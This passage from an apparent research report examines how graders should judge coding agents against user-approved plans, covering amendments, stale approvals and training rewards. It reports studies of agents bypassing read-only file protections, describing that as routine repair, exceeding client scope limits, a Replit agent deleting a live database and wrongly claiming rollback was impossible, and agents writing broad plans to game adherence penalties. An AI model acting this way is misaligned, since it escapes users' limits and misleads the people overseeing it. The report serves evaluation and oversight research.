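The study's findings don't fully apply to coding agents. Participants were doing other people's tasks and earned a small bonus for good plans and correct results. A developer knows their own project better, but may also be busier and less inclined to read the plan. Participants were also judging whether the plan would work. Users who check for that can easily overlook whether the plan allows too much, since a plan can fix the dates correctly and still include an edit to export/money.py.

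### Approving a short plan

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared a plan mode for spreadsheets with an agent that started work at once. The 24 participants preferred the plan mode and did less refining afterwards, because they had settled more of their requirements by answering the agent's questions. The finished workbooks showed no notable differences, so people can like a planning step and find it useful even when it doesn't improve the result.

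The prototype's plans had at most seven one-sentence steps and left out low-level details. This keeps them readable but limits what a user's approval establishes. For example, a user who accepts "add a chart of spending by category" hasn't accepted any particular change to the cells behind the chart.

The agent also asked clarifying questions, which users could skip. It didn't repeat skipped questions, and if it needed an answer, it stated an assumption in the plan instead. A user who then approved the plan without comment may have agreed with the assumption, had no opinion on it, or not noticed it. A grader therefore learns much less from the approval than from an answer to the question.

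Kumar and colleagues also let users run only part of a plan. In their example, someone making a household budget runs the first four steps, looks at the spreadsheet and then continues. The first approval covers only those four steps, and the user gives the next one after seeing some results. This is better evidence of acceptance than one click at the start, but it interrupts the user more often.

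### Regretting work that went well

Users can also object to something they told an agent to do. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks with made-up documents. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student a preview. The email actually went to a test account. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

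| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without their explicit authorisation. The assignment check had higher stakes, yet students had little desire for the agent to ask first. This is probably because the check only gave them an answer they could verify, while the email reached someone else and couldn't be unsent.

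The task was to draft and send an email, although the name suggests that the agent went beyond its instructions. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The students had accepted the goal and the action, but they hadn't accepted the message itself because it didn't exist when they gave the instruction.

Users also approve plans before the content of the planned actions exists. "Edit export/dates.py" describes an edit the agent hasn't written yet, so the user can approve the choice of file but not the code. This matters a good deal for a plan that ends with "notify the affected customers". It matters less for most code than for an email, since the user can read the diff and undo the edit.

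No student saw or approved a plan, so the study can't show how much a plan would have reduced the regret. All the students also did the tasks in the same order. The email got the lowest score for success, so some of the unhappiness may have been about the email itself. But nearly all of the students asked for a preview, and a plan listing "send the email" wouldn't have given them one.

### What users complain about

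Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for similar complaints on a much larger scale. They collected 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI and coding agents. From these they built a list of 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. A language model then searched the posts for accounts of such failures and labelled each one, finding 6,623 in 4,367 posts.

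Several of the categories concern plans and permission.

| Category | What the agent did | Failures | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departed from the expected steps, including those of an accepted plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Took on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
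| Under-escalation | Took a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Planning failure | Made a plan that didn't fit the task | 117 | 1.8% |
| Role boundary violation | Acted outside its role, for example by editing in plan mode | 52 | 0.8% |

Execution deviation and unsanctioned scope expansion are separate categories, much like deviation and overreach in this report. Execution deviation includes skipped and reordered steps, and it can occur even if the user never approved a plan. So the two shares shouldn't be added and reported as 19% overreach.

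The categories can overlap, though. To illustrate execution deviation, Mittal and colleagues used a scenario based on real posts. An agent proposes to stop an app from creating two kinds of notification and to add a helper that the user can run later to delete the old ones. It then runs a command that empties the entire production database. This departs from the plan, but it is also overreach by any definition.

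The percentages are shares of the failures found in posts, so they don't show how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many tasks went well for people who didn't post, and people are more likely to write about a wiped database than a skipped test. How often a category came up on Reddit also had almost no correlation with how many participants in the survey described below had experienced it (ρ = 0.03, where 0 means no relationship).

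The model's labels are fairly reliable, but it missed many failures. On 95 posts that two of the researchers also labelled, its precision was 0.95, so nearly all its labels were right. Its recall was 0.66, so it missed about a third of the failures the researchers found. Most of those posts were ones the model had already flagged, so it may have missed a larger share in the full collection.

In the survey, 73 experienced users each read about five kinds of failure and rated how severe each was and how easy it was to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures rated as more severe tended to be rated as less easy to notice (ρ = −0.61, p = 0.002). Users rated getting round a security control and taking a serious step without asking as both severe and hard to notice. Mittal and colleagues don't list execution deviation among the categories that were significantly more or less severe than the rest.

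Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, and many were imagining a failure they hadn't experienced. Those who had experienced one tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice. People also can't report failures they never noticed, so the survey can't measure how many failures users miss.

If the worst departures from a plan are also the hardest to see, users may miss the ones a grader most needs to catch. In that case, a user approving the plan beforehand and not complaining afterwards is poor evidence that the run was acceptable.

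### Why a skimmed plan still counts

Someone who holds the contract view can concede most of this and still defend the plan as a standard. The agent wrote down what it intended to do and then did something else without disclosing the change, and the user can fairly object to that even if they only skimmed the plan. In the database scenario, the agent had said that the deletion would wait for the user, which was false whether or not the user had read it.

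One student in the OpenClaw study asked for a schedule and complained that the agent had also created a file and "failed to mention" it. Eight of the 20 students were surprised by the file, though the schedule itself was useful. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the failure to tell people about the file bothered them more than the file itself.

This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower claim than the contract view. An undisclosed change isn't always one the user forbade. In run C, the agent ran existing tests that weren't in its plan, and nobody would mind. Telling the user about a change also doesn't make it permitted. If the agent in run E reports its edit to shared/timezone.py as soon as it finishes, it has been open about the change but still made it without asking.

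A user's complaint that an agent went out of scope depends more on what the plan said than on whether the user approved it. An agent that says "I'll edit only export/dates.py" and then edits two files has misled the user, even if the harness never asked for approval. Approval makes the complaint somewhat stronger, because the user let the agent start on the basis of what it said. Approval can also weaken a complaint about an edit that the plan did list. If the plan listed export/money.py and the user missed it, the agent disclosed the edit, and the user can only say that they didn't want it.

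A grader can also check disclosure well. One survey participant learned how far their agent had overstepped by reading the diff, and now reads it every time instead of trusting the agent's summary. A program that compares the diff with the plan can do part of this checking on every run, including runs where the user would have noticed nothing.

### What a grader may infer from approval alone

A grader may infer from approval alone that the user let the agent start and that the agent had permission to make the specific changes the plan clearly named. Suppose a three-line plan lists export/money.py and the user approves it. The grader shouldn't penalise the agent for editing that file unless the agent had reason to think the user had misunderstood. But the grader also shouldn't record that the user wanted the edit. If the user later objects, the fault probably lies in the plan or in how the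 product presented it, and a developer would want to know about it.

The grader can't infer from approval that the user understood the whole plan, accepted side effects it didn't mention, approved code the agent had yet to write, or prohibited everything the plan left out. In run E, approval supports the finding that the agent changed a shared file without disclosing the change beforehand. To call the edit overreach, the grader needs something more, such as an exclusion in the plan, a rule for unlisted actions, or evidence that the edit affected other people's work.

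The user's actions before approving the plan can supply some of that evidence. Suppose the agent's first draft includes "tidy up export/money.py" and the user deletes that line. If the agent edits the file anyway, the deletion is an explicit refusal, which is much better evidence than a file's absence from the list. Comments and answers to the agent's questions can be just as useful. But the final plan won't show the deleted line, so the harness has to keep the earlier drafts as well as the approved version.

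All of this evidence dates from before the agent changed anything. It shows what the user accepted given what they and the agent knew then, which may no longer be enough once the agent learns something new while working.

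## When the plan has to change during the task

An agent often learns things while it works that it couldn't have known when it wrote the plan. In runs E and F, it finds that the wrong invoice dates come from shared/timezone.py, a file the approved plan doesn't mention. The agent edits the file without asking in run E, but in run F it stops and makes the same edit only after the user approves.

If a grader fails both runs, it penalizes the agent for finding the real fault. Passing both would ignore whether the agent had permission. To tell the runs apart, the grader has to check why the plan changed and what the user had agreed to by the time the agent acted.

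### Why plans change

| Cause | In the invoice task | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false assumption | The fault is in shared/timezone.py | The route, which may now lead outside the scope |
| A failed step | The test won't run because a package is missing | The route, unless the repair needs a new permission |
| A changed environment | A colleague rewrites export/dates.py after the user approves the plan | Perhaps neither, but the approval may no longer apply |
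| A new user request | "Fix the dates in the PDF invoices too" | The scope |
| A method the agent prefers | The agent would rather replace the date code with an outside library | The route, by choice |

Only the new request widens the scope by itself, because it comes from the user. A false assumption gives the agent a good reason to ask for a wider scope, but the agent still has to ask before changing shared/timezone.py, unless the scope already covers that file.

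A step can fail because something is broken or because someone has blocked it on purpose. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* shows how easily agents confuse the two. The study continued 100 real coding sessions and made the file that the agent needed to edit read-only. Three models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs, often describing it as a fault to fix, which some of them may have believed. Kimi K3 was the only model that a written rule didn't fully stop. It still got around the protection in 13 of 100 runs, and in one of those it acknowledged the rule and then decided that it had to "work around it".

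A change in the environment can also shrink the scope, for example if the user withdraws a permission mid-task. Users seldom complain that agents fail to adapt to such changes, and Mittal and colleagues found only 35 such complaints in their collection of Reddit posts.

An agent's preference is the weakest reason for changing the plan. The agent needs no permission to write the date function differently inside export/dates.py, but adding an outside library affects everyone who maintains the project. An agent can also present a preference as a necessity, so a grader should look for evidence that the planned method had failed.

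Checking each new action against a list of permitted actions can miss a change in scope. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent diagnosing a failed deployment. The agent is allowed to select unreviewed code and to send customer traffic to the code it selects, but it must get a review before doing both. After a setback, it rewrites its goal as "production responds" and drops the review. Every remaining action is on the permitted list, but the new plan sends customer traffic to unreviewed code, which the user ruled out.

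Their test therefore compares whole sequences of actions. If the user has already authorised every sequence the revised plan allows, the revision changes only how the agent does the task. If the plan allows any sequence the user hasn't authorised, the agent needs permission. In 96 constructed cases, a program applying this kind of check let the task finish in all 48 with harmless revisions and prevented every forbidden result in the other 48. However, the program needs the limits in a structured form approved by the user or a trusted service, and most coding plans are ordinary text.

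### How to amend a plan

When a change would take the agent outside the plan, it should:

1. stop before the first action that departs from the plan;
2. state what it found and how it knows;
3. propose the new change, including its likely effects;
4. wait for the user's answer;
5. work from the amended plan, which replaces the old one as the standard for grading.

According to *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on approval in unattended systems, a stopped agent should hand over the reason it stopped, a record of the state it observed, and a proposed next action that it has prepared but not carried out. In run F, the agent might report that shared/timezone.py applies a time difference twice and that six other modules use the file. It could then propose correcting the shared file and leaving export/dates.py alone.

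The agent has to explore before it can write a message like that. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising limited exploration at the start and treating any expansion as a separate request. The agent should explain in that request what extra access it would get and whether a less intrusive option exists, so that the user can choose. In the invoice task, the less intrusive option is a correction inside the export module, which would leave the other six modules wrong.

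A refusal also has to limit what the agent can request afterwards. In *Kaer* (2026), a system for replanning work shared among several agents, a repair can give a subtask a new capability only if the user authorises it. If the user refuses, the software rejects the repair and blocks repeats of the same request for the same failure, so the planner can't keep asking until the user gives in. The system also limits how many failures in a task can lead to a repair request.

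For grading, the time of each approval matters. Let aₜ be the action the agent takes at time t, Pₜ the plan in force at that moment, and I the actions too ordinary to list. Then aₜ is overreach on the amendment view if:

aₜ ∉ Pₜ ∪ I

The earlier formula for this view combined the plan, the ordinary actions and everything approved mid-task into a single union. This works when the user adds to the plan but can go wrong when the user replaces part of it. Suppose the user in run F agrees to correct the shared file instead of export/dates.py. If the agent then edits both, the union counts both edits as in scope, even though the revised plan allows only the edit to the shared file. The two edits together might correct the dates twice and make them wrong again.

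An amendment also doesn't apply retroactively. If the agent edits the shared file at 10:00 and the user accepts the edit at 10:05, the user has decided to keep the work, but the agent still made the edit without permission.

### Why approval depends on the state of the project

UT Austin teaches that approval should bind "one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal". In its example, an agent prepares to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The approver sees the student, the opening times and a digest of the questions (a short code that changes if the questions change). They also see the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it isn't published yet. The approval can be used only once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before publishing, the program checks that all of this still holds. If anything has changed, the agent must stop and prepare a new request.

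The same problem arises with a coding plan. The agent writes the invoice plan after reading one version of the project. Suppose a colleague merges a rewrite of export/dates.py while the user is reading the plan. The plan's wording is the same, but approving it now permits an edit to code that neither the user nor the agent has seen. If the harness stores the project's version identifier with the plan, it can detect the change before the agent starts.

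*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. For example, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version. Vendors had fixed all 17 faults, and the collection doesn't show how common such faults are.

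The same paper tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 service tasks under a prompt that allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent finished the task with an unauthorised change when nothing else blocked it.

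| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. When there was no signal, some failures weren't the agent's fault, because its tools couldn't reveal the change. But GPT-5.6 Sol also went ahead in 8 of the 14 cases where ordinary reading would have revealed the change, and Sonnet did in 9.

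The three newer commercial models nearly always respected a change once they were told about it, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for changes. Developers therefore can't rely on agents to look for stale approvals, and the harness has to recheck the conditions when the agent acts.

However, rechecking can be too strict. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval covered one version of an entire record, so a change to a field the agent had never read still caused a refusal. In another case, all five models sent two approved changes together. The first change created a new version of the record, which invalidated the approval for the second.

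If an approval required the whole project to stay unchanged, it would expire after the agent's first write in a multi-step plan. In the invoice plan, that would happen as soon as the agent added a test. A better rule is to recheck only what the user's decision relied on, such as the contents of export/dates.py before the agent first edits it. UT Austin likewise requires exact approval only for effects with outside consequences, such as emails, grades and deployments. It lets agents make local, reversible edits automatically if someone can see the diff.

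### What an agent can repair

According to *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), the important question after a violation is whether the run can still recover. If an agent has relied on old data, skipped a confirmation or followed a plan that a failed step has invalidated, a monitor can block the next action and make the agent replan. In one example, an agent tries to issue a refund before the shop has received the returned item. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

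Once the agent has sent an email, submitted an order, disclosed private information or destroyed data, later steps can't simply repair the run. The agent should abort, restart or hand the problem to a person. Barke and Murali suggest requiring every irreversible action to follow from an authorised plan. Their paper is an essay, so it doesn't test how well this rule works.

Run E can move from one group to the other without the agent doing anything more. While the edit to shared/timezone.py is only on the user's machine, one command can undo it. If the user merges it and a nightly job sends 3,000 invoices, undoing the edit won't recall them. The agent should therefore ask while a "no" would still help.

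An agent may be wrong about what it can repair. UT Austin describes a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, losing records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then said rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and promise that a change can be undone when it can't.

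Repairing the damage also doesn't make the original action authorised. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* tells its judges to count an agent's attempt to get around a file's protection even if the attempt failed or the agent later restored the protection. This is the right rule for deciding whether the agent overreached. A separate score for consequences can give the agent credit for the repair.

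### When the goal lies outside the scope

Sometimes an agent has no permitted way to complete its task, and the only correct action is to stop. *ScopeBench* tests this with 30 tasks in which an agent checks the security of a web application for a client. The goal of each task is to retrieve a code that the agent can reach only by breaking the client's limits.

In one task, the agent has an ordinary user's account on a helpdesk and has to find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The agent is allowed to try opening the ticket directly, but this fails. It can find a function that would reassign the ticket to its own account, but the client has told it not to change who owns a ticket. In some runs, agents found the function and stopped without using it.

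Every task has three versions. One sets no limits, so it measures whether the model can retrieve the code. Another states the limits in a short, casual message, and the third states them in a formal brief that lists what is in and out of scope. Eight models each attempted every version three times, for a total of 2,160 runs, 1,440 of them with limits.

A program first checks whether the agent submitted the correct code, which proves a violation under the limits. A judge model then reads the other runs and decides whether any action crossed the boundary. It has to cite the action and the limit it broke. An attempt counts even if the application blocked it, but merely thinking about one doesn't. If m is the share of runs with a correct code and q is the share of the rest that the judge flags, then:

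estimated violation rate = m + (1 − m)q

For Claude Opus 4.8, m was 9.4% and q was 22.7%, which gives a scope violation rate of 30% across its runs. The table gives all figures as percentages and combines the two versions with limits. The last column corrects for the judge's tendency to flag too much.

| Model | Retrieved the code, no limits | Submitted the code despite limits | Stayed in scope | Stayed in scope, corrected |
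| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1 | 9.4 | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8 | 23.3 | 42.8 | 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 18.9 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 65.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4 | 20.0 | 60.6 | 66.9 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2 | 4.4 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2 | 4.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 |

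Opus was more capable than Sonnet and twice as likely to stay in scope, so skill at the task doesn't determine whether a model keeps to its limits. Trinity's high score is harder to interpret because Trinity rarely retrieved the code even without limits, so it may often not have got far enough to exceed them.

The two checks found 558 violations, but submitted codes revealed only 227 of them. In 46 of the others, the agent retrieved the code but never submitted it. In multiple runs, the agent crossed the boundary, recognised what it had done and then searched for a permitted route until it ran out of turns.

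The formal brief didn't help overall, as the violation rates for the two wordings differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Opus violated the casual brief 11.1 points more often than the formal one, but 30 tasks are too few to say much about one model.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an agent can usually reach its goal without breaking a rule. All the tasks concern web security and resemble a hacking contest, so some models may have detected that they were being tested. The client also set the limits in these tasks, and an agent might treat limits from its own plan more loosely because it wrote that plan partly by guesswork. The study scores whether agents exceed a limit but not whether they ask to change it, and asking is what distinguishes run F.

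### Four ways to grade a change

A grader could judge an unplanned change by whether the agent disclosed it, whether the user permitted it, whether someone can reverse it, or whether it turned out well.

| Standard | Run E | Run F | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Passes if the agent reports the edit | Passes | Treats telling the user as asking the user |
| Permission | Fails, unless the scope already covered the edit | Passes | Relies on the user having understood the request |
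| Reversibility | Same result as F | Same result as E | Ignores approval |
| Hindsight | Same result as F | Same result as E | Ignores approval and rewards luck |

Disclosure distinguishes the runs only if the agent in run E doesn't disclose its edit. Requiring agents to disclose edits beforehand doesn't fix this, because the agent can announce the edit and make it a second later. The wording of a disclosure can also mislead. In one run from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that a file was deliberately protected, then described removing the protection as a routine repair.

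A reversibility test can't distinguish the runs, since they contain the same edit. It would also rate run F poorly if the user knowingly approved an irreversible change, such as deleting a faulty set of invoices.

Judging the edits by their outcome has the same defect. Both look bad if another team's program breaks because it had been compensating for the old dates, even though the user in run F accepted that risk, and both look good if nothing breaks. Santos-Grueiro found this problem in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, after adding a permission that the customer could withdraw just before the agent acted. In 13 runs, the agent made a change after losing permission, and the official scorer gave all 13 full credit because it checked only the final database. The agents often had no way to know about the withdrawal, so the fault was mainly in the scoring.

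Permission is the only standard that reliably separates run E from run F, but it has problems in both. In run F, the agent might have told the user that only the invoice export uses the shared file. The user's "yes" would then rest on a false statement, so the grader would have to read what the agent told the user as well as the answer. In run E, the permission standard gives the edit the same verdict as the rewrite of invoice amounts in run D, although only the edit in E served the user's original request.

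A more useful grader decides first whether the agent had permission and reports the other matters separately. The rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* comes close to this. It uses two separate scales from 1 to 10, one for how far the agent exceeded its permission and one for the consequences. Disclosure can lower the permission score but not the consequence score, and the quality of the result affects neither.

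Run F should get a 1 for permission under this rubric because the user approved the change first. Run E could get a 5 if the agent reported the edit afterwards and a 6 if it said nothing. But the rubric gives only a 2 to a small, disclosed change that the task strictly required. If the agent reported the edit, a judge who thinks the invoice dates had to be fixed at the source could give Run E a 2, while one who notes that a correction in the export module would also have worked could give it a 5.

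Graders have the same difficulty. A person checked ten runs from each of the study's judges. The person and the judges agreed in every case they could decide about read-only files and borrowed credentials, but in only seven of ten cases about whether an agent had acted when the user only asked a question. All three disagreements concerned edits to comments or documents, which the person had considered too minor to count. In *ScopeBench*, all five experts agreed on 68 of 100 runs, and the judge matched them on 67 of those. Eight of the judge's nine false alarms were on runs that at least one expert had also flagged.

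These samples are small, but they suggest that a grader can usually tell when an agent has crossed a clear limit. It can therefore tell run E from run F if the record includes the amendment and either the plan or the user had set a clear limit. Careful people will still disagree about whether the edit in run E was justified without permission.

### The cost of asking

If permission is what counts, the safest agent is one that asks about everything, and nobody would use it. Let p be the chance that the user would refuse a change, L the loss if the agent makes it anyway, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when:

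pL > c

Suppose an interruption takes ten minutes, including the time the agent spends waiting. If there is a 5% chance that the user would reject the shared edit, and cleaning up after it would take eight hours, the expected loss is 24 minutes. That is longer than the interruption, so the agent should ask. For running the existing tests, the chance of refusal might be one in a thousand and the loss half an hour. The expected loss is then about two seconds, so the agent should run them without asking.

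A developer can use this calculation to decide which kinds of action need approval. An agent shouldn't use it to excuse a particular edit, because it would be estimating p and L itself while trying to finish the task. The downside of asking for approval also grows with repetition, since users who face many requests may start approving them without reading.

Agents can ask for approval less often without exceeding what the user has approved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that several tool calls may carry out one decision, so a new call doesn't always need a new approval. Once the user in run F has approved the correction to shared/timezone.py, the agent can add an import to that file and rerun the test without asking again. It can also finish investigating before it asks, so the user gets one request covering all the changes instead of four in a row.

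### When nobody is there to answer

An agent working overnight may reach step four of the amendment procedure when no operator is available. UT Austin's rule is that an operator's absence never counts as permission. The judges in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* apply the same rule to locked files. They don't excuse an agent because the user was away or in a hurry, or because the user had approved the change before anyone knew about the lock.

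While waiting for the user's answer, the agent can finish the parts of the plan that don't depend on it and write the proposed correction as a separate patch, clearly marked as not applied. In the morning, the user can decide whether to apply the patch, having lost only the hours spent waiting.

A fallback approved in advance is better still. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, coding agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result to a live system, but their permission to do so had been withdrawn without notice. The user's release instructions named a separately approved test system to use in this case. When the service blocked the live release, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

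The decision is harder when waiting also does harm. Suppose the invoices go out at midnight, the user is asleep, and the plan doesn't cover delaying them. Correcting the shared file may break other teams' programs overnight, but if the agent waits, thousands of customers will get invoices with the wrong dates. Pausing the export would probably do the least harm, but the user hasn't allowed that either.

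UT Austin allows for an emergency path with stronger identity checks, fuller logs and a review afterwards, but someone has to build it beforehand. Without one, the agent should send an urgent message through any channel it is allowed to use, prepare the patch and leave the shared file unchanged. If it makes the edit anyway, the grader should record an unapproved change and note separately what harm waiting would have caused. The developer may then decide that the plan should have included permission to pause the export.

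## What happens when plan adherence is rewarded in training

When a grader misjudges a finished run, the mistake affects only that run. But if a developer uses the grader's scores as a reward, training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well, including behaviour the developer didn't intend. Researchers have already rewarded agents for following plans, though to improve task results rather than to keep agents in scope.

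### Rewarding the agent or the planner

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, trained three small language models on household tasks, question answering, crafting and a word game. In the first of three stages, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied a plan and revised it after every action. The model in training chose the actions. Its reward was the sum of three scores, after scaling:

- format: 1 if the output had the required layout, otherwise 0;
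- adherence: 2 if the action fully matched the current step of the plan, 1 if it partly matched, and 0 if it didn't;
- performance: 2 if the agent finished the task efficiently, 1 if it finished with wasted steps, and 0 if it didn't finish.

DeepSeek-V3 also judged adherence and performance. In the second stage, the model learned to write plans, and a score for plan quality replaced the adherence score. The third stage rewarded only format and performance.

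The table gives average scores on six tests, two of which involved kinds of tasks not in the training data. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on format and performance, without a plan.

| Model | Ordinary training | All three stages | Without the first stage | Separate planner and executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.59 | 68.53 | 64.98 | 64.36 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 63.33 | 70.43 | 66.63 | 65.51 |
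| Qwen3-8B | 67.00 | 69.77 | 68.36 | 67.11 |

Leaving out the first stage lowered scores by 2.9 points on average. That stage also rewarded format and performance, so the loss of the adherence score may explain only part of the drop. Using the rewards from all three stages at once lowered scores by 2.3 points. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicts between the rewards. Early in training, for example, the model wasn't yet good enough at following plans to learn from a reward for writing them.

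This adherence score would give the edit to export/money.py in run D a 0 because the edit doesn't match the current step, a mismatch that the phase-based score from Liu's study missed. But the planner then sees the edit and rewrites the remaining steps. If the new plan says to finish the changes to export/money.py, the next edit to that file gets a 2. No user accepts the revision, and the tests don't include a user whose limits the agent could exceed.

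Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, rewarded the planner instead. Their method, EAGLET, trains one model to write plans for other models, called executors, which carry them out and don't change during training. Each executor attempts the task with and without the plan, and the planner's reward for that executor is:

g × (1 + α)^(n − m)

Here g is 1 if the executor completed more of the task with the plan than without it, and 0 otherwise. The executor took m steps with the plan and n without it, and α sets how much saving steps adds to the planner's reward. The reward adds the results for a strong executor and a weak one, so that the planner isn't rewarded for tasks the strong executor would have finished anyway.

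With these plans, the average score on three sets of tasks rose from 39.5 to 59.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. The reward doesn't depend on whether the executor followed the plan. An empty plan such as "make the changes needed" would earn little reward because it wouldn't help the executor. But "start with export/dates.py and change anything else in the folder if necessary" might help as much as a precise plan, so the reward wouldn't discourage plans that permit too much. It could also discourage plans that tell the agent to stop and ask, since asking adds a step.

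### Penalising agents for exceeding set limits

As of November 2026, no published work appears to reward or penalise an agent for departing from a user-approved plan. Liu and colleagues called for training that teaches models to follow the plans they receive, but they studied existing models. The closest work penalises agents for exceeding limits the researchers set.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on simulated workflows. In one of them, the agent completes jobs using its own computer and an outside service, which it may call only a limited number of times. The software lets it exceed this limit, and the extra calls produce more real work. One version of the model was rewarded only for the amount of work it did. Another lost 1 point in any run where it broke a stated requirement, even if it later corrected the problem.

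| Result | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke a requirement | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished without breaking one | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Made use of a larger allowance when given one | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The last row suggests that the penalised agent hadn't simply become timid. Some of what it learned carried over to new tasks. In one, an approval came with new rules the agent had to satisfy before publishing. The penalised agent finished safely in 62.5% of runs, compared with 27.1% for the agent trained on work alone.

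These results also count against leaving scope out of the reward. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation, further training that rewarded only work raised the rate of profitable violations to 97.9% on the service task. A developer worried about the side effects of a penalty would need to weigh them against this increase in violations.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, set limits separately for each task. They scored how much authority the task needed in six respects, including writing data, running code and reaching outside systems. If z is the authority the agent used in one respect and e is the amount the task needed, the excess is:

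max(z − e, 0)

Training does not penalize the agent for using less authority than the limit allows. After training on 1,500 tasks, the same kind of small model finished safely in 98.48% of test runs, up from 64.36%. The share of runs in which it used excessive authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tests, the other two finished safely about 86% of the time, compared with 97.63% for the best. The tasks were also largely synthetic, and restraint learned on them may not carry over to other settings. In an outside test where agents chose between tools with more and less authority, the trained model chose tools with too much authority in 45.0% of cases and the original model in 45.2%. The rate fell to 38.05% only after further training on 400 tasks, half of which resembled that test.

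In both studies, the agent could avoid the penalty only by staying within the limits. An agent that writes its own plan could also avoid it by writing wider limits.

### Why a broad plan can pay

Suppose training penalises every unapproved addition to a plan that the agent wrote. The agent can write a specific plan, or a broad one that covers anything it might need to do. Let:

- p be the chance that the agent has to depart from the specific plan;
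- L be the penalty for departing from it;
- q be the added chance that the approver rejects the broad plan;
- c be the cost to the agent of a rejection.

On average, the specific plan costs the agent pL in penalties, while the broad plan costs an extra qc in rejections. The broad plan therefore pays when:

qc < pL

With invented numbers, let p = 0.3, L = 0.5 and c = 0.2. The specific plan then loses 0.15 in reward on average, so the agent gets more reward from a broad plan unless q exceeds 0.75. For that, the approver would have to reject broad plans at a rate more than 75 percentage points higher than specific ones.

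Reinforcement learning makes behavior that earns more reward more common, so a few broad plans early in training could be enough to start the trend, even if the agent never works out that broad plans score better. The adherence score would then improve even if the agent kept making edits like the one in run D, because its plans would permit them.

A larger penalty makes the problem worse. If L rises to 1, an agent that declares the specific plan loses 0.3 in reward on average. With the broad plan it loses at most 0.2, even if the approver rejects the plan every time, so it always does better with the broad plan.

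The true value of q may be small, since the people in He's study trusted faulty plans as often as sound ones. People also couldn't review every plan during training. Lu and colleagues used 5,725 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so one pass through the data would produce 91,600 plans if the agent wrote one per attempt. A developer would probably have another model approve the plans or skip approval. Without approval, q is zero and there is no penalty for a broad plan.

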